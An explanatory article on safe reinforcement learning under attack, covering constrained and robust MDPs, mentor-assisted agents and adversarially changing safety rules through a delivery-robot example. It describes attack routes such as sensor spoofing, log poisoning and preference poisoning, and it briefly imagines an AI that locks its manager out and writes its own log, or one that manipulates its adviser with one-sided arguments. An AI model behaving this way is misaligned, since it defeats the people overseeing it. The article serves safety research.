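# Safe reinforcement learning under attack in partly unknown environments

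## What it means to learn safely under attack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that measures how well each action turned out. Engineers use it to play board games, steer robots and cars, and tune language models to people's preferences. Because no teacher shows the agent the right action, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of those results will be bad.

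*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as collecting as much reward as possible "while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment". Research on robustness studies how an agent copes when its model of the world is wrong, or when someone falsifies its sensors, its data or its surroundings. The survey treats these as different problems, the first about explicit limits and the second about uncertainty. A machine operating in the world can easily face both, because it has to respect a limit while it is still learning how its environment behaves, and someone may be trying to make it fail.

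### A robot beside a stairwell

A delivery robot carries parcels across an office building by one of two routes. The short route runs beside an open stairwell and earns a reward of 10 per trip. The long route has no stairs and earns 6. The robot falls on the short route with probability q, which it does not know. To keep the arithmetic simple, it earns the 10 even if it falls. The building's owner tolerates falls on at most 5% of trips.

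The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. For the robot, a state is a position in the building and an action is a movement. The unknown q is the transition probability that a trip past the stairwell ends at the bottom of the stairs. The next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

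A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that halts whenever it sees a red light at a crossing. They also point out that what the agent observes may differ from the true state, if only because sensors are imprecise. Without a safety limit, the best policy π is the one with the highest expected total reward,

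J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A robot that maximises J alone takes the short route whatever q is, since 10 is more than 6.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall. Somebody then has to guess the right size of penalty, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that a weighting of this kind does not guarantee that the limit holds. The constrained MDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps reward and harm apart. It adds a second signal, the safety cost, and the problem becomes:

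maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected total cost under the policy and d is the threshold. Give the robot a cost of 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and count each trip as one episode. Then C is just the probability of a fall per trip, and d is 0.05. If q = 0.02, the short route is within the limit and the robot should use it. If q = 0.2, the short route breaks the limit four times over and the robot should go the long way round.

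When q = 0.2, the constraint still allows the robot to take the short route on some trips. If the robot takes it at random with probability 0.25, it falls on 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of trips, which is within the limit, and earns an average of 7 per trip instead of 6. The building's owner may not have intended to allow this, but the best policy in a constrained MDP often randomises in this way to use its full allowance.

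Many algorithms reach the solution by having the agent maximise reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm raises the weight λ when the expected cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below. With q = 0.2, λ settles at 20, because 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6 and the two routes are equally attractive. When λ is below 20, the robot takes the short route every time, so it falls on a fifth of its trips while λ is still rising.

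### What an adversary may touch

An adversary is whoever or whatever chooses disturbances, false observations, false feedback or changing rules to make the agent fail. It may be a saboteur. It may equally be a second program that engineers train to expose weaknesses, or a mathematical stand-in for bad luck. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For the robot it helps to split up the environment and to add the safety rule itself:

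- Observations. A projector throws a false edge onto the floor, and the camera places the top step 30 cm from where it is. This is an observation attack, a bounded change to what the agent perceives that leaves the true state untouched.
- Actions. Malware in the motor controller turns a command to steer left into a slight drift to the right.
- Physical surroundings. Someone waxes the floor beside the stairs, and q rises from 0.02 to 0.2.
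- Training feedback. Someone edits the trip log so that falls appear as clean deliveries. The general name for tampering during learning is poisoning, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists versions aimed at rewards or costs, at actions before they take effect, and at the transitions themselves.
- The safety rule. The limit drops overnight from 5% to 1%, or near misses start to count as falls.
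- The conduct of other agents. A second robot crowds the first one towards the stairs without touching its electronics. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes research in which attackers train an agent for exactly this, to disrupt its victim by interacting with it.

The timing of an attack matters as well as its target. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates poisoning during training from attacks that alter the inputs of a trained agent. The edited log is an example of poisoning because it ruins what the robot learns, whereas the projector alters the robot's inputs and works just as well if the robot has learned its routes perfectly.

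Any useful result also has to assume a limit on the adversary's strength. If the adversary can grease the short route and lock the doors on the long one, the robot has nothing to learn and no safe choice. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical problem for training, because disturbances add up over a sequence of actions. An overly aggressive attack can make the task effectively unsolvable, while a weak one teaches the agent little. Nearly every theorem and experiment therefore sets a budget for the attack, such as a maximum shift in the camera image or a maximum force on the chassis. For example, a robot that keeps half a metre from the top of the stairs can tolerate a 30 cm error in its distance reading, but a 60 cm error could send it over the edge.

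### Averaging over ignorance or assuming the worst

In a partly unknown environment, the agent has some reliable prior knowledge (a model, bounds, data or an adviser) but does not know the full dynamics. Suppose the robot has reason to believe that q is either 0.02, if the floor is dry, or 0.2, if it is waxed. The robot can handle the remaining uncertainty in two ways.

The agent can assign a probability to each possible environment and pick the policy that does best on average across them. If the robot assigns a one-in-ten chance to the floor being waxed, its overall fall probability on the short route is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038, and the route is allowed. The route is no longer allowed once the chance of wax exceeds one in six.

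Alternatively, the robot can assume the worst, setting q to 0.2 and ruling out the short route however unlikely the wax is. This is wasteful if cleaners wax the floor twice a year. It makes more sense against a saboteur, who has a reason to wax the floor if they learn that the robot relies on it being dry, which makes the one-in-ten estimate meaningless.

The formal version of the pessimistic approach is the robust MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set and the agent assumes the worst member. The problem is to find

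max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of J(π, P),

where P is a full list of transition probabilities and 𝒰, the uncertainty set, contains every list the agent considers possible. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game between the agent and an adversarial "nature" that picks P to minimise the agent's reward. The simplest sets are intervals, such as q between 0.02 and 0.2. Grand-Clément motivates them with limited data: an agent that estimates its transition probabilities from a finite record can end up with a policy that performs well for the estimate and badly for values close to it. The margin around each estimate can shrink as observations accumulate.

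Robustness in this sense does not guarantee safety. The robot's reward on the short route is 10 for every possible q, so a robust MDP based only on reward still favors that route. To protect the stairwell, the worst case has to apply to the cost too, so that C(π, P) stays at or below d for every P in the set.

It also matters how long the adversary must stick to its choice. Grand-Clément describes a small MDP with two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, where the agent does not know which is which. The best policy that ignores history tosses a coin on every visit. A policy that looks at the first outcome and then repeats or switches reaches the good state every time afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 for the first policy and about 4.3 for the second. This gain depends entirely on the adversary fixing its choice at the start. If it can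 choose afresh on each visit, the first outcome carries no information about the next, and tossing a coin is again the best the agent can do. Similarly, the robot can learn about wax that someone applied once, but this is much harder if the wax comes and goes with the robot's own habits.

### How strong a guarantee is

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of formulating a safety constraint. Four broad strengths of guarantee are enough here, and the robot example shows how much they differ.

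The most common definition of safety is a bound on expected cost, as in the constrained MDP above. With q = 0.02, the short route comfortably satisfies this bound, yet the chance of at least one fall over 100 trips is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The bound keeps falls rare on average but does not prevent a first fall.

A learning agent often cannot meet even that bound from its first trip, so theorists instead bound the total violation, which is the amount by which the safety cost exceeds its threshold, summed over learning. If q = 0.2, every trip by the short route exceeds the threshold by 0.15. A robot that takes the short route for its first 40 trips and the long route from then on has a total violation of 6, or 0.006 per trip over 1,000 trips. The violation is "sublinear" if the total grows more slowly than the number of trips, so that the average goes to zero. Theorists also add up the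 reward lost during learning, compared with the best allowed policy, and call this total regret. When q = 0.02, each needless detour adds 4 to the regret, so an agent that takes the long route forever does not count as a good learner.

Sublinear violation is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Some bounds let episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. Under such a bound, 120 trips by the long route, each 0.05 under the limit, cancel out the 40 bad trips, even though the robot is still damaged. A decreasing average violation also doesn't help if the robot's first fall puts it in a trap, a state from which it can never recover the value it has lost.

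Safety with high probability is stricter. The owner might require a 95% chance that the robot completes 100 trips without a fall. For that, q can be at most about 0.0005, or one fall in 2,000 trips, which is a hundredth of the 5% limit. Wachi and colleagues report that constraints of this type are hard to solve directly and that most researchers approximate them. A standard approximation is to limit the expected number of failures over the whole run, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one failure. "With high probability" can also describe a theorem that holds except in the unlikely event that the agent's data were misleading. Such a theorem may still guarantee only a limit on expected cost.

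The strictest constraint allows no violations at all. If q is above zero, this rules out the short route, so the robot always takes the long one and earns 6. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints this strict usually bring more safety and less reward. Engineers tend to enforce them from outside the learning algorithm, for instance with a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions from those the agent can choose. The shield needs its own source of information about which actions are unsafe.

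### During learning or only afterwards

Each of these guarantees can apply throughout learning or only to the final policy. Kushwaha and colleagues say that most theoretical results concern the final policy, and that safety during learning typically requires extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe initial policy.

For example, the robot can learn q only by walking past the stairs. If q were above 0.05, a run of 59 trips without a fall would happen less than 5% of the time, so 59 clean trips are reasonable evidence that the route is within the limit. If q is actually 0.2, a robot that completes all 59 trips even after falls will fall about twelve times. A robot that gives up at the first fall avoids most of that damage, but if q is 0.02, it has only a 30% chance of completing the 59 trips, so it will usually abandon a route that it was allowed to use.

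Some algorithms try to limit the cost after every update. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, changes the policy in small steps and bounds the new expected cost by

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the size of the step and ε measures how much the new policy can change the expected cost from any one state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. A cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 in discounted terms, so the bound carries information only if ε is below roughly 0.07. The method may well do better in practice than its bound, but the bound itself leaves a lot of room for harm.

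Prior knowledge helps the robot more. If it starts with an upper bound of 0.2 on q, it can take the short route with probability one quarter and stay within the 5% limit on every trip, including the first. It then needs about 236 trips in all to make 59 past the stairs. The plan is safe because of that initial bound. If a saboteur can push q to 0.4, the rate of falls doubles to 10% through no fault of the learning algorithm.

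Five questions therefore matter for any claim that an agent learned safely under attack. The answers here are for the robot that explores on a quarter of its trips.

1. What did the agent know beforehand? That the long route has no stairs, and that q is at most 0.2.
2. What could the adversary do? Wax the floor, as long as q stays within that bound.
3. What kind of guarantee does the agent have? A bound on expected cost: falls on at most 5% of trips.
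4. When does it hold? From the first trip until the robot decides that the short route is safe enough to use every time.
5. What breaks it? A floor more slippery than the bound allows, or an edited log. Fifty-nine false entries are enough to send the robot past the stairs on every trip, and with q = 0.2 it then falls on one trip in five.

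## An agent that asks a mentor before risky steps

The delivery robot could explore safely only because it already knew something about the two routes. Without such knowledge, no learning algorithm can guarantee both safety and reward.

### Two doors

The robot is in a corridor with two doors. One door leads to a loading bay, where the robot earns 1 per step forever. The other leads to an open lift shaft, a trap where it earns nothing forever. The robot also earns nothing while it waits in the corridor, but it can still leave. The shaft is behind the left door in world A and the right door in world B, and the worlds are otherwise identical.

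Until the robot goes through a door, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it goes through the left door first with probability l, through the right door first with probability r, and otherwise waits forever. It reaches the loading bay with probability r in world A and l in world B. Since l + r is at most 1, at least one of l and r is at most a half. So with any learning algorithm, the robot ends up with nothing at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. A robot that never opens a door avoids the shaft but gets no reward in either world.

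*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar argument with two actions and describes how theorists usually avoid the problem. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting point after each one or treat past disasters as given when they calculate regret. Algorithms designed this way for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is harmless in a simulator but not when the algorithm controls a spaceship or a surgical robot.

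### Exploring until something breaks

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. It requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it happens to be, rather than as well as it could have done from the start. A robot at the bottom of the lift shaft satisfies it, since no action there is better than any other.

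Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Its one assumption about the true environment, which they call "No Heaven", is that no course of action brings near-maximal rewards for ever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, which means roughly that from some time on the agent could not cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer harm itself would have lost most of its normal abilities.

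The proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action n times and then gives it up for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it try number n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If each dangerous attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

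The theorem does not specify when the destruction occurs, and it does not apply to an agent whose designers can rule out some environments beforehand. But it covers every asymptotically optimal agent known when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, and it holds for those agents even without the No Heaven assumption.

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, can fail because it stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the beginning is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its probability that the step never comes rises to 102/103.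 Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps taking the first action. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

### Handing over the move

The robot in the corridor could also ask someone who knows the building. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy gives the agent an extra action called delegation. When the agent delegates, an adviser (a "mentor" in other authors' work) chooses an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the adviser's action and the resulting state.

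Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and so never enters a trap, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε. Kosoy calls such an adviser "ε-sane". It may hesitate or take poor but harmless actions most of the time.

The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses and gives them equal probability. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

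1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis that remains. If the adviser might take the action under all of them, the agent goes ahead. If even one of them implies that the adviser would never take it, the agent delegates.
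3. After each step, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the adviser's choice.
4. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the corridor, the robot has two hypotheses, one for each world. Suppose the adviser waits nine times out of ten and otherwise walks into the loading bay. If the robot draws world A, it plans to go through the right door. The adviser would never do that in world B, so the robot delegates. Each time the adviser waits, the robot learns nothing and delegates again. It takes ten delegations on average for the adviser to go through a door, which rules out one hypothesis.

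The same reasoning limits the number of delegations in general. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so each delegation yields on average at least of the order of ηε of information. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε). The agent deletes improbable hypotheses because otherwise a one-in-a-billion possibility could make it delegate for ever. It may delete the true hypothesis this way, but the probability of that is at most η(N − 1).

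Let h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With suitable choices of η and T, Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than h^(3/4) and that the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). Falling into a trap early would cause regret proportional to h, so the probability of an early fall must go to zero as h grows. The agent also gets close to the best possible reward, even if its adviser rarely takes the best action.

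The constants in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and ordinary mistakes that are easy to repair, the bound on lost reward drops below 10% only when h is about 600 billion steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The agent might do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The assumption that the adviser never enters a trap is also fragile, because the agent accepts any action that the adviser takes with a probability above zero. Suppose the adviser opens the wrong door by mistake once in a billion times, and the robot's hypotheses include this fact. Then the adviser might open either door in either world, so the robot has no reason to delegate. It draws a hypothesis at random, immediately walks through a door, and falls down the shaft half the time.

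Kosoy's proof also needs a finite number of states and hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues drop both conditions with an agent called Mentee, which considers every computable environment. Mentee hands control to its mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. The probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a test on 10 × 10 grids, each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and falling into one brought a penalty of 30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random except to avoid them. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, though, and the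 theorem does not rule out Mentee destroying itself while acting on its own mistaken belief.

### When the adviser fails too

All of this depends on a competent adviser whom nobody has deceived. An earlier forum post by Kosoy addresses part of the problem by allowing for "corrupt" states, in which both the adviser and the reward signal become unreliable. The delivery robot, for example, might be in a corrupt state if it has locked the building's manager out of the control room and is writing its own delivery log. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, studies the case where only the reward signal is unreliable.

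The remedy is to treat corruption as a trap. In each hypothesis, the agent replaces the corrupt states by a single inescapable state with reward zero, and then runs the usual algorithm. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, proves the same kind of regret bound for this version, provided that the agent starts in an uncorrupt state and that the following hold in every uncorrupt state:

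- No action that the adviser might take can lead to a corrupt state.
- The adviser never destroys long-term value.
- The adviser takes a nearly optimal action with probability greater than ε.
- Some action that is at least as close to optimal is certain to keep the agent uncorrupted, so that avoiding corruption costs next to nothing.

The hypotheses must also agree about the reward wherever they agree that the agent is still uncorrupted. Otherwise the agent could not tell which rewards to believe.

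The first condition assumes that much of the problem is already solved. An adviser fails it if a skilled manipulator can talk them into a bad action, or if they recognise the manipulation only after it is over. Kosoy concedes that the requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the adviser must already be able to avoid every catastrophe.

In forum discussions, a critic put a harder case to Kosoy, in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible builds a complicated gadget. The adviser doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy replied that a sensible adviser would never build something they did not understand, so the agent could not do it either. To keep this from ruling out every complicated plan, the adviser would write down their reasoning in a diary before acting. The agent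 would then have to justify its own plans in the same diary, with explanations that the adviser could have produced. Kosoy granted that this was not enough to prevent manipulation, since the agent could list every argument for a plan and none against it, but hoped that a method based on debate would help.

The critic also doubted that ignorance was the main danger, since a capable AI might cause a catastrophe on purpose. Kosoy answered that most such cases still result from ignorance. One of the agent's hypotheses might predict everything correctly for a long time, then make a false prediction at a critical moment that leads the agent into disaster. The hypotheses would then disagree about which action is safe, so the agent would delegate, and the adviser's choice would be evidence against the false hypothesis. This works if the agent is still considering the true hypothesis and the adviser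 knows what to do. When the critic asked whether the method offered more than having a human review every action, Kosoy said that the current version was more or less a way of doing that with less human effort.

Kosoy later weakened the demands on the adviser, who no longer has to be able to prevent a catastrophe but must still recognise the solution. The later theorem divides uncorrupted states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is pending, and it allows the adviser a small rate of harmful mistakes in the dangerous ones. In Kosoy's example, someone has to enter a code of n binary digits to avert a disaster that may strike at any step with a probability of about 1/n⁵. The adviser can only find the code by wandering through about 2ⁿ possibilities, so the disaster almost certainly strikes first. But the adviser sometimes confirms the right code on reaching it, and almost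 never confirms a wrong one. An agent with a short list of candidate codes can use this to find the right one, and its probability of disaster shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4).

A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the related complaint that another of Kosoy's schemes still needs people who can accurately judge their own chances of success. Cohen and colleagues would choose the mentor to suit the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. They also point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. In such cases, it is safer for the agent to copy the mentor's actions than to ask the mentor to approve the agent's plans.

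### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A real-world agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem with no reward apart from survival. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a camera image, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action for that input. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities over the actions taken. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

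Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the time horizon T grows. Sublinear regret would not be enough. For example, a risk of 1/√T per step goes to zero as T grows, but for T = 10,000 it is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 1 in 10⁴³. The agent can meet the stricter requirement because it knows T in advance and can be more careful when it has to last longer.

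To transfer knowledge between similar inputs, they assume "local generalization". Write μ(x, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action on x. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. In words, if the mentor has shown the agent what to do on x′, doing the same on a nearby x adds little risk. If L is 0.1 per metre, an answer that the robot received 20 cm away adds at most two percentage points of risk at that step.

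Plaut and colleagues prove that, with this assumption alone, the worst-case regret goes to 1 if the number of questions is sublinear in T. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To show this, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and a question in one section reveals nothing about the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe across about 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in 80,000.

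The way out is to restrict what the mentor might do. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, where no mistake is fatal. They allow two versions of this condition:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an opponent can force on a learner by choosing inputs one at a time. The inputs may then be fully adversarial.
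- The class has a finite VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its policies can label in every possible way. This is a weaker demand on the class, but the opponent may then choose only a distribution for each input, and it must not concentrate the inputs too tightly.

For example, the class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some threshold" has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep placing obstacles ever closer to the unknown threshold.

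The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights and finds the closest earlier input on which the mentor, when asked, took the action this policy recommends. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance limit reduces the harm from each mistake. Together they make both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

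### Irreversible dynamics without resets

Survival alone is a narrow goal, and the 2024 model compares the agent's performance with the mentor's only on the same inputs. If a robot falls down the shaft, the comparison should include the reward it missed by never reaching the loading bay. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when they run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor enters the loading bay and the agent enters the shaft, the regret is close to T.

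The same algorithm also achieves sublinear regret in reward if local generalization holds for the transition probabilities, meaning that taking the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. Because the agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, its behaviour satisfies the survival bound for every set of probabilities that obeys local generalization. Plaut and colleagues set these probabilities to the chance that the next state falls in some given set. The bound then implies that the states the agent visits are distributed almost like the mentor's, so the agent cannot end up in a trap much more often than the mentor does. Its regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times a quantity that goes to zero, which is sublinear.

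The mentor may be imperfect, but this agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's reward, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward as long as its adviser is safe and sometimes right. If the mentor falls down the shaft on one run in a hundred, this agent may do so too. Plaut and colleagues suggested in 2024 that where no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

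Handling unfamiliar states makes the agent learn very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a state, regret and the number of questions over T steps both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with n = 1 asks on about 3% of a million steps. With n = 10 it asks on more than half of them, and would need about 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the rate down to 1%. An agent that learns from camera images would be slower still, because each image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples to start from.

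### Ignorance or an adversary

Kosoy's bound applies to an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis on its list is true. It holds for all of them, so an opponent could choose the worst one before the agent starts. After that, the environment and the adviser follow fixed probabilities. Cohen and colleagues' theorems cover a wider range of environments, because a computable environment may respond to everything the agent has done and could therefore contain an opponent. But for Mentee they guarantee only that it eventually does as well as its mentor would in the same situation, which helps little if the opponent has already trapped it.

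The 2024 theorem of Plaut and colleagues allows an active adversary. The adversary can choose each new input, or its distribution, after seeing everything that has happened so far, and it can change the probabilities of catastrophe from step to step within the limits of local generalization. In the 2025 theorem for MDPs, the adversary fixes the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the mentor's policy before learning begins. That theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes the environment during training, for example by waxing the floor halfway through the robot's training.

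Plaut and colleagues' theorems assume that the adversary cannot falsify the mentor's answers or the agent's view of its own state. The 2025 algorithm has to measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built yet. An attacker who can alter the camera image can target this measurement. If the projector makes the top of the stairs look like a stretch of corridor where the mentor once told the robot to drive on, the robot will not ask for help.

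## Learning when an adversary changes the safety rule

An agent with a mentor can ask what is safe before it acts. Other agents learn the safety rule only after acting, which makes them vulnerable to anyone who can change it. If the owner of the building where the delivery robot works tightens the limit on falls overnight and the robot is not told until evening, it follows the old rule all day.

Theorists study this problem as the online constrained MDP. Learning lasts for T episodes, and each one goes as follows:

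1. The adversary chooses the rewards and safety costs of every action in every state.
2. Without seeing them, the learner chooses a policy and follows it to the end of the episode.
3. The learner sees the rewards and costs, either for every state and action ("full feedback") or only for those it visited ("bandit feedback").

The transition probabilities are fixed but unknown to the learner. Each episode starts from the same state, so the learner can't stay trapped after an episode ends. After each episode, the learner sees the true rewards and costs, so the adversary can't poison this feedback.

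### Two ways to count violations

Let r_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π in episode t. Let g_t(π) be its expected safety cost minus the limit, so a positive value means the policy exceeds the limit. Lowering the limit has the same effect on g_t as raising the cost.

The learner competes with a single policy π\*, the one that would have earned the most over all T episodes while meeting the constraint on average:

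π\* maximises Σ r_t(π) subject to Σ g_t(π) ≤ 0.

If π_t is the policy that the learner follows in episode t, its regret is

R_T = Σ r_t(π\*) − Σ r_t(π_t).

There are two measures of total violation, a net one and a positive one:

V_T = Σ g_t(π_t) and V_T⁺ = Σ max(0, g_t(π_t)).

Safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the net violation V_T, but not in the positive violation V_T⁺.

The right measure of violation depends on what the limit protects. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, mention programs that bid for advertising space on a budget, where underspending on Tuesday makes up for overspending on Monday. For physical safety, only a bound on positive violation is much use, since avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier one, as Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial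 MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*.

### Why no learner can keep both totals low

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that an adversary can prevent any learner from matching π\* while respecting the constraint.

In one example environment, there is one state and two actions, and every episode is a single round. Action B always has reward 0 and cost 0. Action A always has reward 1, and its cost is +1 in each of the first T/2 rounds. After that, either the rule relaxes and A's cost is −1 in every remaining round, or the rule stays strict and A's cost stays at +1.

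Let k be the expected number of times the learner plays A in the first half. Its observations in that half are the same in both futures, so k is too.

- If the rule relaxes, the costs of A cancel out over the whole run. Always playing A therefore meets the constraint on average and earns T. The learner earns at most k in the first half and T/2 in the second, so its regret is at least T/2 − k.
- If the rule stays strict, every play of A adds 1 to the violation and B never reduces it, so the violation is at least k.

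If k is T/4 or more, the learner's violation is at least T/4 in the strict future. If k is smaller, its regret is more than T/4 in the relaxed one. Both bounds grow linearly with T, so the learner cannot guarantee that regret and violation are both sublinear. Better exploration would not help, because even a learner that knows everything about the environment and the current rule would still need to know the future rule. A proof in *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (2026) also uses two sequences that are identical for the first half.

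The adversary in the original proof reacts to the learner. The learner's bold action always earns 1, and the adversary decides in each round whether it costs +1 or −1. The cautious action always costs −1 and earns 0 or less. The adversary sets the bold action's cost to +1 until the learner's overall share of bold actions has dropped to three quarters, then sets it to −1 for the same number of rounds, and repeats. At the end of each cycle, the two costs have been set equally often, so always taking the bold action would have met the limit on average and earned 1 per round, while the learner has earned at most 7/8 per round. If the learner instead keeps its share of bold actions above three quarters, the cost stays at +1 and the learner breaks the limit indefinitely.

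Mannor and colleagues also worked out the average reward a learner can guarantee, which in this game is 1 − s, where s is the share of costly rounds. When s is one half, the learner can be sure of only half the reward that π\* would have earned.

### Competing with a policy that is safe in every episode

The impossibility depends on the choice of the comparison policy π\*. In the relaxed future, always playing A breaks the limit in each of the first T/2 rounds, and only the later rounds offset these violations. If π\* must instead satisfy g_t(π\*) ≤ 0 in every round, playing A even occasionally breaks the limit in the first half, so the best allowed policy is to always play B. This policy earns nothing, and a learner that follows it has no regret and no violation.

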